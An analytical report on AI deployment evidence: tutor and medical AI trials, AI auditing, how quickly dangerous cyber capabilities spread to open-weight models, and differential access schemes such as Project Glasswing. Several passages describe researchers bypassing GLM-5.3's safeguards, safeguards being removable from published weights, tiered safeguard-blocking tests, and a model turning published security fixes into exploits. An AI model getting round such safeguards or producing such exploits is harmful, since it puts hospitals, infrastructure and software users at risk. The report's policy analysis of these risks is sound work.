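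Their figures leave some doubt about this. For a problem that GPT Base always got right, the estimated loss in the exam was 3.5 points, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. This matters today because current models rarely get school mathematics wrong. Any harm that came from pupils copying errors should largely have gone, although the temptation to copy is probably stronger.

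GPT Tutor also had two things that GPT Base lacked, the solutions and the rule about hints, and the experiment can't show which of them protected the students. The experiment covered one school, and students took the exam straight after practice, so it doesn't show what they would have remembered a month later. Even so, it is the cleanest evidence that the arrangements around an AI model can change its effect, because students in the same school used the same model on the same problems and the researchers randomly assigned the classes. The study was published in a journal in 2025 under a new title, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, which describes the finding better.

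The safeguards didn't require retraining the model, but teachers had to supply material for 57 practice problems, and a teacher and another staff member watched each class to make sure students didn't open other websites. At home, a student who wants the answer can leave a tutor that gives only hints and ask an ordinary chatbot.

How students use AI may matter as much as the software. In a randomised experiment with university students, Reyes found that access to AI improved learning and that the gains lasted at least a week. Students who asked the AI to explain ideas wrote better essays without it a week later, while those who had it write text for them improved only while they could use it. But the students chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

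### Three tutor trials from 2026

Google and its partner Fab AI ran the most encouraging of three randomised trials reported in 2026. They enrolled 1,763 pupils from 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools in Sierra Leone (*Teaching with Gemini*, 2026). For eight weeks, half of the classes used Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini that asks questions and seldom gives solutions, in about half of their mathematics lessons. The teacher introduced each lesson, the pupils worked with Gemini in pairs, and the teacher then led a discussion. Teachers in both groups had the same day of training, so the training alone can't explain the difference between the groups.

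The classes with Gemini gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations. An outside company wrote and marked the tests, which is reassuring because Google ran the trial on its own product. The comparison classes had ordinary lessons, so the result combines the effects of the AI, the devices, the work in pairs and perhaps the novelty.

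Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained most. By the trial's estimates, a pupil who began one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, and one who began the same distance below gained about 0.06. So the benefit varied greatly even within one setting, with the same lessons and software. Google and Fab AI suspect that motivation, reading and familiarity with computers hold weaker pupils back, and they do not expect more capable models alone to solve this.

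The Tennessee trial had much less effect. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed low-performing pupils at 18 middle schools for two years. Pupils in the programme used Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, in their existing daily remedial sessions, with its AI tutor Khanmigo available to coach them. Their mathematics improved by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as other studies have found for Khan Academy without AI.

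Nearly all the pupils tried the AI tutor at least once, but LA School Report quotes the researchers as saying that "engagement was thin". According to Chalkbeat's *Do kids actually use AI tutors*, those who did use it would often go off topic or try to persuade it to give them the answer. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that a keen pupil could use it as a good tutor, but that most pupils don't use it that way. LA School Report describes another AI tutoring programme that also had low use. Pupils were supposed to use it for two half-hour sessions a week, but averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another.

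The trial can't directly show how little the tutor added. Its registered plan, *AI-Powered Tutoring*, was to give all the students access to Khanmigo, so no group used Khan Academy without it. The conclusion depends on comparing the trial with earlier studies of other pupils.

An AI tutor appears to have done harm at a US university. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu et al., October 2026) reports on a trial with 30 instructors. Between sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower where students had the tutor. This fits the Turkish result, but a final grade is a less precise measure of learning than an exam that all students take under the same conditions.

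### Why these trials can't isolate the setting

Of the three trials, the one with the most active teachers had the best outcome. The teachers may be the reason, but the trials differ in too many other ways to establish that.

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | US university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Gemini's Guided Learning | Khan Academy with Khanmigo | A tutor built into courses |
| Learners | Pupils in grades 7 and 8 | Low-performing middle-school pupils | University students |
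| Use | In pairs, in lessons led by a teacher | In daily remedial sessions | Alongside a course |
| Outcome measured | A test written for the trial | National percentile ranks | Final grades |
| Effect in standard deviations | +0.26 after eight weeks | +0.06 to +0.08 over a school year | −0.37 |

Gemini may have been a better tutor than Khanmigo. Pupils in ordinary classes may be keener than pupils in remedial sessions, and eight weeks may be too short for the novelty to wear off. The technology changed even within the Sierra Leone trial, where Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three weeks. With three results and at least four differences between the trials, any of these explanations could be right. Conversely, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, warn that organisations may credit or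 blame a model for results that came from workflow, incentives or the way people used it.

Measuring gains in years of schooling causes another problem. Google and Fab AI say that 0.26 standard deviations equals 1.2 to 1.7 years of ordinary progress in low- and middle-income countries. This implies that a typical pupil there gains about 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations a year. Where pupils normally learn faster, the same 0.26 would equal fewer months of schooling.

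Researchers also have to decide how to account for pupils who hardly use the software. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, writes in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that the number to focus on from Tennessee is 0.14, the estimated effect of a full year of active participation. That is a reasonable estimate of what the programme can do for a pupil who takes part. But a school district that buys it also has pupils who don't take part, so the smaller figure, which includes them, is a better guide for the district. Much of a setting's influence comes from whether people use a tool at all, so an estimate that adjusts for low use removes some of the difference that a comparison of settings should measure.

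A better design would give every school the same product and vary only the support. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal came close to this in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, a study of 83 government boarding schools in Uttar Pradesh, India. All the schools had access to Khan Academy, and the researchers tested whether more structure for using it would lead to more and better practice. They reported large learning gains. They argue that such software often disappoints because schools have to solve technical problems, rearrange timetables and change teaching routines before they know whether it works. The study was about Khan Academy's exercises, so it doesn't settle how much support would improve the results of an AI tutor.

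None of the trials described here varied both the setting and the model, which researchers would have to do to compare their effects. They could, for example, randomly assign 40 schools to four groups, using either an older or a newer model, with or without teacher-led lessons. If the older model with a teacher did better than the newer model without one, schools would know to spend their money on teacher-led lessons rather than on the newer model.

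Some evidence suggests that effects don't differ greatly between settings. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis of university studies, found no significant variation by academic discipline, length of use, AI platform or model version. Even moving from ChatGPT-3.5 to ChatGPT-4 made no detectable difference, perhaps because the tasks rarely needed the stronger model. But these categories are coarse, and two history courses can use the same chatbot in opposite ways. The Turkish experiment would count as one subject, one platform and one model, although its two tutors had different effects.

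### Medical knowledge with and without people

In medicine, the gap between what a model knows and what people achieve with it can be very wide. Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence*, from October 2026, provides a good measure of what AI can do alone. Its system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system made the right diagnosis 83% of the time, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. These are large advantages, but the simulations don't include patients who forget to mention a symptom or who go home and ignore the advice.

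In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 ordinary people in Britain written descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some participants could consult one of three chatbots, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. The others used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

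When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than people without a chatbot. The models alone chose the right care 56.3% of the time, and their users less than 44.2%. Users left out details that mattered and did not always take up a model's correct suggestions. The researchers also ran the test with computer-simulated patients, and the results did not predict these failures. This is a reason to be cautious about any result from simulated cases, including Microsoft's.

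The participants were only imagining that they were ill, and a person with real chest pain may describe it more carefully. Newer models may also be better at getting missing details from users. If so, greater capability would narrow the gap, but measuring by how much would require another test with people.

GPT-4o did much better when clinicians in Nairobi used it. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics, worked with OpenAI on AI Consult, which uses the model to check a clinician's notes in the background and warn of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, published in 2025, covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it.

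The benefit depended on how Penda introduced the tool. At first, clinicians with the tool left serious warnings unresolved about as often as expected without it. The rate fell only after managers began to coach staff, track how they responded and encourage them to act. The model and the clinics stayed the same, so this change is better evidence about the setting than any comparison between Kenya and Britain. It is still weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because clinicians might have learned to use the tool with practice anyway.

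Penda and OpenAI both had an interest in a good result, and the reviewers judged written records, which the tool might have improved. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups. The study shows fewer errors in care, which is closer to realised impact than a test score. It does not establish that patients became healthier.

Comparing Nairobi with the British experiment has the same weakness as comparing the three tutor trials. Bean's participants had no medical training and had to start the conversation themselves, while Penda's clinicians had examined a real patient and received warnings without asking for them. Training, the design of the tool and the task all favoured Penda. A health service would have to vary them separately to find out which mattered most.

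### Which differences could someone change?

Some of these differences came from decisions that a particular person or organisation could have made differently, and others from conditions that nobody can change quickly.

| What made a difference | Who can change it | Roughly how long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| What German radio broadcast | The government in control of the stations | Weeks |
| Whether a tutor gives hints or answers | The developer, or a school that writes its own instructions | Days, plus teachers' time |
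| Whether lessons include time and a task for using the tutor | Teachers and school districts | A term |
| Whether clinicians act on warnings | Managers of the clinic | Months |
| How a firm hires, promotes and organises staff | Its owners | Two or three years |
| Pupils' reading and mathematics, the supply of qualified teachers, public attitudes | Governments and families, gradually | Many years |

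The times are rough judgements, except in the radio and takeover cases, where they were observed in the studies. Most of the quick changes are to the design of the tool and the routine around it. These also have the best evidence, partly because researchers can vary an instruction within a few weeks but can't randomly assign a country to have more qualified teachers. The shortage of trials on slow conditions is therefore no guide to how important those conditions are.

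A quick change to how software is used can sometimes make up for skills that are slow to teach. People in Bean's experiment did not know which details a chatbot needed, and teaching everyone would take years. Penda avoided a similar problem by having the software read notes that clinicians wrote anyway. The German broadcasts and the Sierra Leone lessons show the limits of this approach, because the same programme or lesson affected people very differently depending on where they started. If a ministry gives every school the same tutor and lesson plans, average results may improve while the gap between strong and weak pupils grows.

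Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) argue in *Open Veins of AI Auditing* that governments' ability to check what they buy depends largely on money, so it may be quicker to change than it looks. They count fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia over ten years, although researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. The lack of checks matters because systems often fail on people unlike those in their training data. For example, commercial face-recognition services that did well on Western benchmarks did much worse on Indian faces. A child-welfare system that scored 3.9 million children in one Latin American country turned out mainly to detect poverty.

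Galdon Clavell and Magaard want development banks and charities to fund AI systems only if an independent party evaluates them. They have an interest in this, since their organisation, Eticas, carries out such evaluations. But the proposal is practical, because a funder can add a condition to its next grant without waiting for a new law or regulator. Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028 but sets aside less than half of one percent for oversight and governance, and the government could also revise that share. More funding would not be enough everywhere. Amnesty International had the resources to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana, but could not complete the audit because it was denied access to the system.

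## How long can restricted access keep a dangerous capability from spreading?

On the day a new model finishes training, its developer can decide who may use it, so access is quicker to change than practices in clinics or classrooms. But the decision covers only that model, and the developer's rivals keep working on theirs.

### From open weights to vetted users

Publishing a model's weights, its trained parameters, is the most open form of access. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), credits open-weight models with letting users keep their data private, adapt the model to their work and count on it not to change. But the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model.

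A developer keeps those powers if it runs the model on its own servers and customers send requests over the internet. It can then block dangerous requests with classifiers, which are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. A more cautious developer also checks who a customer is before relaxing any safeguards. Under the most restricted access, only the developer's own staff can use the model.

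One model can have two forms of access at once. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and explained in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that they are the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. In the earlier notation, *C* is the same for both and *A* differs. This lets approved specialists do work that the safeguards might block for everyone else, but it depends on Anthropic keeping the weights private, because anyone who stole them could ignore the rules for both versions.

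In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of its model GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register for the models that are best at exploiting security flaws. The Reuters journalists Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai justified publishing the weights by arguing that small security teams and the developers of open-source software should have advanced defensive tools too.

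GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, got past them with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers published this for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. However, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found similar weaknesses in the previous version. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack. Better safeguards would not have solved the problem, because people who have the weights can remove the safeguards.

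### Why restrictions wear off

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain the spread of capabilities through the falling cost of computation, or "compute". A developer spends *i* dollars. Hardware turns the money into a number of operations, *f*ₕ(*i*), and algorithms turn those operations into a level of performance, *p*:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)).

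AI performance gets cheaper each year because chips do more computation per dollar and algorithms need less computation. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of this. The access effect is that more developers can afford any given level of performance. The performance effect is that any given budget buys better performance, so the developers with the most money continue to reach new capabilities first. A start-up may eventually be able to train a model as good as today's best, but by then a large company will be training a much better one.

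Large companies lose this advantage where performance has a ceiling. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending more now improves them very little. A capability can also do serious harm once it reaches a certain level, even if better models exist. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is still dangerous when another company has a better one.

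Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes between frontier targets and fixed-capability targets. A policy with a frontier target concerns the most capable models at any given time. Few organisations have the huge computing cluster needed to train one, so export controls on chips can limit how many do. A policy with a fixed-capability target is meant to keep one particular ability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid, away from people who would misuse it. The number of people to watch grows every year.

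Toner compares this with a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. With AI, she writes, a task that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer's graphics chip took a year or less to match the performance of frontier models.

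### How fast does the cost fall?

Suppose that it costs $100 million to train a model with some dangerous capability, and that this cost falls by a factor of *r* each year. After *t* years it is $100 million divided by *r*ᵗ. It reaches $1 million when *r*ᵗ = 100, which gives

*t* = ln 100 / ln *r*.

| Fall in cost per year | Cost after six months | Time until it costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | $58 million | 4.2 years |
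| Fourfold | $50 million | 3.3 years |
| Tenfold | $32 million | 2 years |

The historical figures in Pilz and colleagues are near the slower end. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell nearly fourfold a year. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed the same performance for a tenth of the price, a fall of about threefold a year. Pilz and colleagues also report that AI chips' performance per dollar doubled roughly every two years, and that better algorithms halved the compute needed for the image test every nine months. Together, those two trends would cut the cost about 3.6-fold a year.

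These figures stop in 2022, and none of them concerns a dangerous capability. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute allow a rough check on a later period. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, scores higher on Epoch's capabilities index than the GPT-4 of March 2023, but took less than a sixth of the compute to train. On that comparison, the compute needed fell about 2.8-fold a year, and the cost fell about fourfold a year if chips kept improving at their earlier rate. Other pairs of models imply very different rates. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then three months old, with about an eighth of the estimated compute. Some of that difference probably reflects how efficiently each company used compute, rather than three months of general progress. A fourfold fall in cost each year is a reasonable estimate for the recent past, but the rate in late 2026 could well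 be faster.

Even if the cost of training fell tenfold a year, it would still be about $32 million after six months, which is more than most criminals could spend. But they can instead use a model that a richer developer has published, and only one developer needs to publish one. Using it can be cheap. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 studied security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six recent releases, for roughly $1,000 each. For a capability like this, how long a restriction stays useful depends less on the cost of training than on how soon someone publishes an equally good model.

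### How far behind are open-weight models?

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best models overall by an average of three months since January 2023. It measured the lag with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests) on one scale. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average since January at four months.

For the newer estimate, the researchers found the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May. They then looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, they recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test results. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the recalculations. This generous rule gave an average lag of four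 months. Requiring the open-weight model to have the higher central estimate raised the average to six months.

Epoch published a separate figure for cybersecurity in October 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on a version of the index made up of cybersecurity tests. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives its score as 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview, also from April, scored 165, and the best closed models had since reached 171. Mantell and Stewart add that some scores come from only a few tests.

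The four-month figure and the six-to-seven-month figure measure different skills, so the increase doesn't show that the gap grew. In July 2026, AISI estimated the lag on cybersecurity at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. It gave the models 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, from June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. In the 32-step simulated attack described earlier, GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI considers the short tasks better evidence because it has far more of them than simulated networks. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 on cybersecurity, but closer overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

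The figures differ partly because researchers measure the lag at different dates. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used another index and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, by the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because nobody had published a better open-weight model. GLM-5.3 was roughly five months behind when Z.ai published its weights at the end of August, and six to seven months behind by the time Epoch reported on it. Attackers can use a model once its weights are out, so the shorter figure is the relevant one for defenders of hospitals and power stations.

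The choice of tests matters even more. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, finds that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten on private ones. For each benchmark, it takes a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart, and measures how many months after a closed model first reached each score an open-weight model did. The lag is probably longer on private tests because developers of open-weight models train more directly for public ones, or leave some of the answers in their training data. GLM-5.2's results fit this explanation. Z.ai placed the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found that it did much worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test that CAISI had written and kept private.

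The private figure could also be too high. People who run private tests often use outside companies to host the open-weight models, and faults in the hosting can lower their scores. Some of the private tests were not fully private, which may have helped closed models.

Models are also hard to compare over several years because benchmarks go out of date. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that models should not all be measured with one set of tests, since each test belongs to a particular era. This may be part of why nobody can say with confidence whether the gap is growing. The LessWrong analysis finds that it has grown since January 2025, while AISI finds that it has narrowed on cybersecurity.

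| Source | What it measures | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| *How far behind are open models* | 17 benchmarks | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
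| CAISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity and overall capability | 4 months on cybersecurity, 6 overall |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability | 2 months at release, 3 a month later |

For cybersecurity, about half a year is a sensible planning figure. But all of these estimates measure how long open-weight models took to match older closed models, not how long they will take to match today's best. AISI warned in July that its result was not a prediction of whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

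Anthropic at first limited Mythos Preview to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing. About five months later, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with similar abilities had arrived, citing GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 still scored five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch's cybersecurity index. In this one case, restricted access therefore delayed the spread of these abilities by about five months, or somewhat longer if GLM-5.3 was not yet similar enough to count.

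Average scores can also make a model look safer than it is. In a joint test by UK AISI and CAISI (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Yet Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. An attacker who can try ten times needs only one success, although real networks have active defenders and alarms, which the simulation lacked.

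### Copying, theft and unreleased models

A company can train its model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. An April 2026 White House memorandum said that models distilled without permission look comparable to the original on selected benchmarks but don't match its full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this gap had existed a few months earlier but no longer always did, and cited the cybersecurity skills of GLM-5.1. Distillation may also explain less of these models' success than people assume. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* suggests a simpler reason that GLM-5.3 succeeded, which is that Z.ai is very good at building models.

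If rivals catch up largely by training on a leading model's answers, limiting that model to vetted users should lengthen the lag. Mythos Preview is an imperfect test of this. Z.ai came close to matching it within about five months despite the restriction, but GPT-5.5 was nearly as good at cybersecurity and had been available to paying customers since April. Z.ai could have learned from GPT-5.5 instead, or from neither model. One company's restriction does little to prevent copying if another company sells access to a similar model.

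Anyone who stole the weights would get the capability with no lag, but the published figures would not change, because a thief has good reason to keep the theft secret. The figures therefore measure when the public gets a capability. A government that expects foreign intelligence services to steal weights should assume that those services have the capability before the public does.

Epoch AI and Raschka both point out that companies may have reached a given level of capability before they released a model at that level, so the true gap between closed and open models is probably larger than the gap between their release dates. Defenders benefit from the extra time only if they know about the capability. Suppose a company trains a model in January and announces it in April, and another company releases an equally capable open model in September. The capability takes eight months to spread,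 but a hospital that learns of it from the announcement has only five months to prepare.

### Stop the spread or prepare for it?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, proposes a nonproliferation policy for AI that terrorists could use to cause a catastrophe. As Toner describes it, governments would track advanced chips, companies would guard the weights of dangerous models, and technical safeguards would make models less likely to help attackers. The policy covers only malicious users, because the paper deals separately with competition between the great powers.

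Toner agrees with much of the reasoning for restricting access. She expects AI to make devastating attacks easier, thinks some people will attempt them, and does not believe society is ready. But she objects to making permanent restriction the goal, because the level of capability that is dangerous in biology or cybersecurity stays fixed while more people become able to reach it. Controls would therefore have to cover more people every year, and would become both more intrusive and less effective. She would instead treat the time before a capability spreads as an adaptation buffer, a period for society to prepare.

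Toner's suggestions for cybersecurity include training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the newest AI into defensive software and planning for recovery after a major attack. For biology, they include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. She calls these a sketch because she is an expert in neither field. Many of these measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

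She doesn't reject restriction altogether. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases, and researchers can do so by forecasting a capability before it arrives. She also thinks many supporters of nonproliferation privately want something similar, such as a delay of a year or two, and are at least as worried about AI systems taking control as about terrorists. If so, part of the dispute is about how they present their case. Her disagreement with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang is about substance, though, because she reads their proposal as an indefinite restriction aimed at misuse.

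Supporters of restriction can reply that defenders adapt too slowly. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Clem Delangue, head of the AI platform Hugging Face, says defences that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open release, calls this overstated and says a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Both claims can be true, because a defence that works everywhere still has to be installed in each hospital.

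Another argument for restriction is that whoever has the best models can use them to defend against weaker ones. Toner accepts that this can work to some extent, but sees it as one use of the buffer and not as a reason to prevent the spread indefinitely. Pilz and colleagues note that a better model may find security flaws before a weaker one can exploit them, but that biotechnology may strongly favour the attacker. For capabilities that favour attackers, they want governments to prepare ways of restricting the spread early.

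The disagreement therefore depends a good deal on how long a particular defence takes. Suppose a health service needs 18 months to replace its vulnerable equipment, and starts when closed models first reach the dangerous capability. If open-weight models reach it six months later, the service will finish a year too late. If every capable developer waits another six months before publishing, and forecasters' warnings let the service start three months earlier, it will still finish three months late. It will then need a temporary defence, a longer delay or an even earlier start. If a single developer publishes without waiting, the service loses the extra six months.

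Events in autumn 2026 suggest that six months was not enough to finish the work in cybersecurity. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October and strain on the specialists who respond to attacks. Lambert takes this as a sign that the system is working, since people are repairing the flaws, but he expects the number of new ones to take a long time to level off. This early evidence doesn't show how much worse October would have been if Mythos Preview had been open to everyone in April.

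Toner admits that her strategy could fail. Several threats might arrive together, or someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She wants preparation to begin when a capability is clearly coming, before anyone has demonstrated it in full. OpenAI had said of its Deep Research system that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner considered that enough warning to start work on the defences.

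## Does it help to give defenders a capability first?

A developer that delays the spread of a capability can choose who gets it in the meantime. OpenAI tried this in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text. The company feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so in February it published only the smallest of four versions. It published two larger ones in May and August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, it shared the unpublished versions with researchers who studied misuse and ways of detecting machine-written text. The delay produced a partial defence, an OpenAI detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output but that the company considered too unreliable to use alone. In August, before OpenAI had published the full model, two graduate students announced they had built their own copy of it.

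OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse of GPT-2. That may be because the delayed release worked or because GPT-2 was never very dangerous. The same uncertainty has arisen with far more capable models.

### Three kinds of differential access

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002). The idea is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed it in *Differential Technology Development* (2022), which emphasises relative timing. For example, a vaccine does much more good if it arrives before the outbreak.

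This is harder to apply to a model that finds security flaws, because attackers and defenders want the same ability. Nobody can build the defensive half first. But a developer can give the whole model to defenders before attackers have anything as good. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, calls this differential access, and IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* describes three approaches to it:

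- Promote Access suits lower-risk capabilities. The developer makes them widely available and encourages important defenders to use them.
- Manage Access suits medium-risk capabilities. The developer controls distribution and gives some defenders priority.
- Deny by Default suits higher-risk capabilities. Only selected defenders get them.

These options lie on a continuum, and defenders get something at every point. The developer chooses between them based on how capable the model is, what role each defender plays and how well that defender could use it. The trade-off is that more dangerous models go to fewer defenders, even though those are the models everyone needs to prepare for.

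### Who got Mythos Preview

The best-documented test of differential access is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026. Anthropic believed that its model Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and decided not to offer it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners: the technology companies Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Apple, Cisco, Nvidia and Broadcom; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

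In the IAPS scheme, this was close to Deny by Default. The case for choosing such large firms is that a fix to widely used software protects everyone who installs it, including people who never use the model. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

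On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have models of this class within six to twelve months. The first rivals appeared sooner than that. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt note in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview on cybersecurity tests within weeks of the April announcement. The open-weight GLM-5.3 followed about five months after the launch.

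Anthropic then looked for ways to help more defenders without giving them the model. From 21 August, companies could have its successor, Mythos 5, scan their code through a product called Claude Security. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that customers receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but can't ask the model to build an attack. This only partly separates defensive use from offensive use, because a list of flaws is also useful to an attacker. Anthropic still has to make sure that customers scan only their own code.

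In October, Anthropic widened access again by introducing three tiers for vetted security teams (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software. Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on a client's systems. Specialized Access has the fewest safeguards, and Glasswing members moved into it.

The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 tasks. The safeguards blocked every task for users outside the programme, 46 for users with Defense Access and none for users with Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards. Protection against misuse by these customers therefore depends almost entirely on how well Anthropic has vetted them.

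### What the defenders found and fixed

Project Glasswing's figures are easy to confuse. Some come from partners searching their own software, and others from Anthropic's separate scans of open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and volunteers often maintain. Some cover flaws of every severity, and others cover only "serious" flaws, those rated high or critical.

Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. The Hacker News reported that by July the partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times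 higher because only some partners answered its survey, but this estimate depends on a guess about the partners who didn't.

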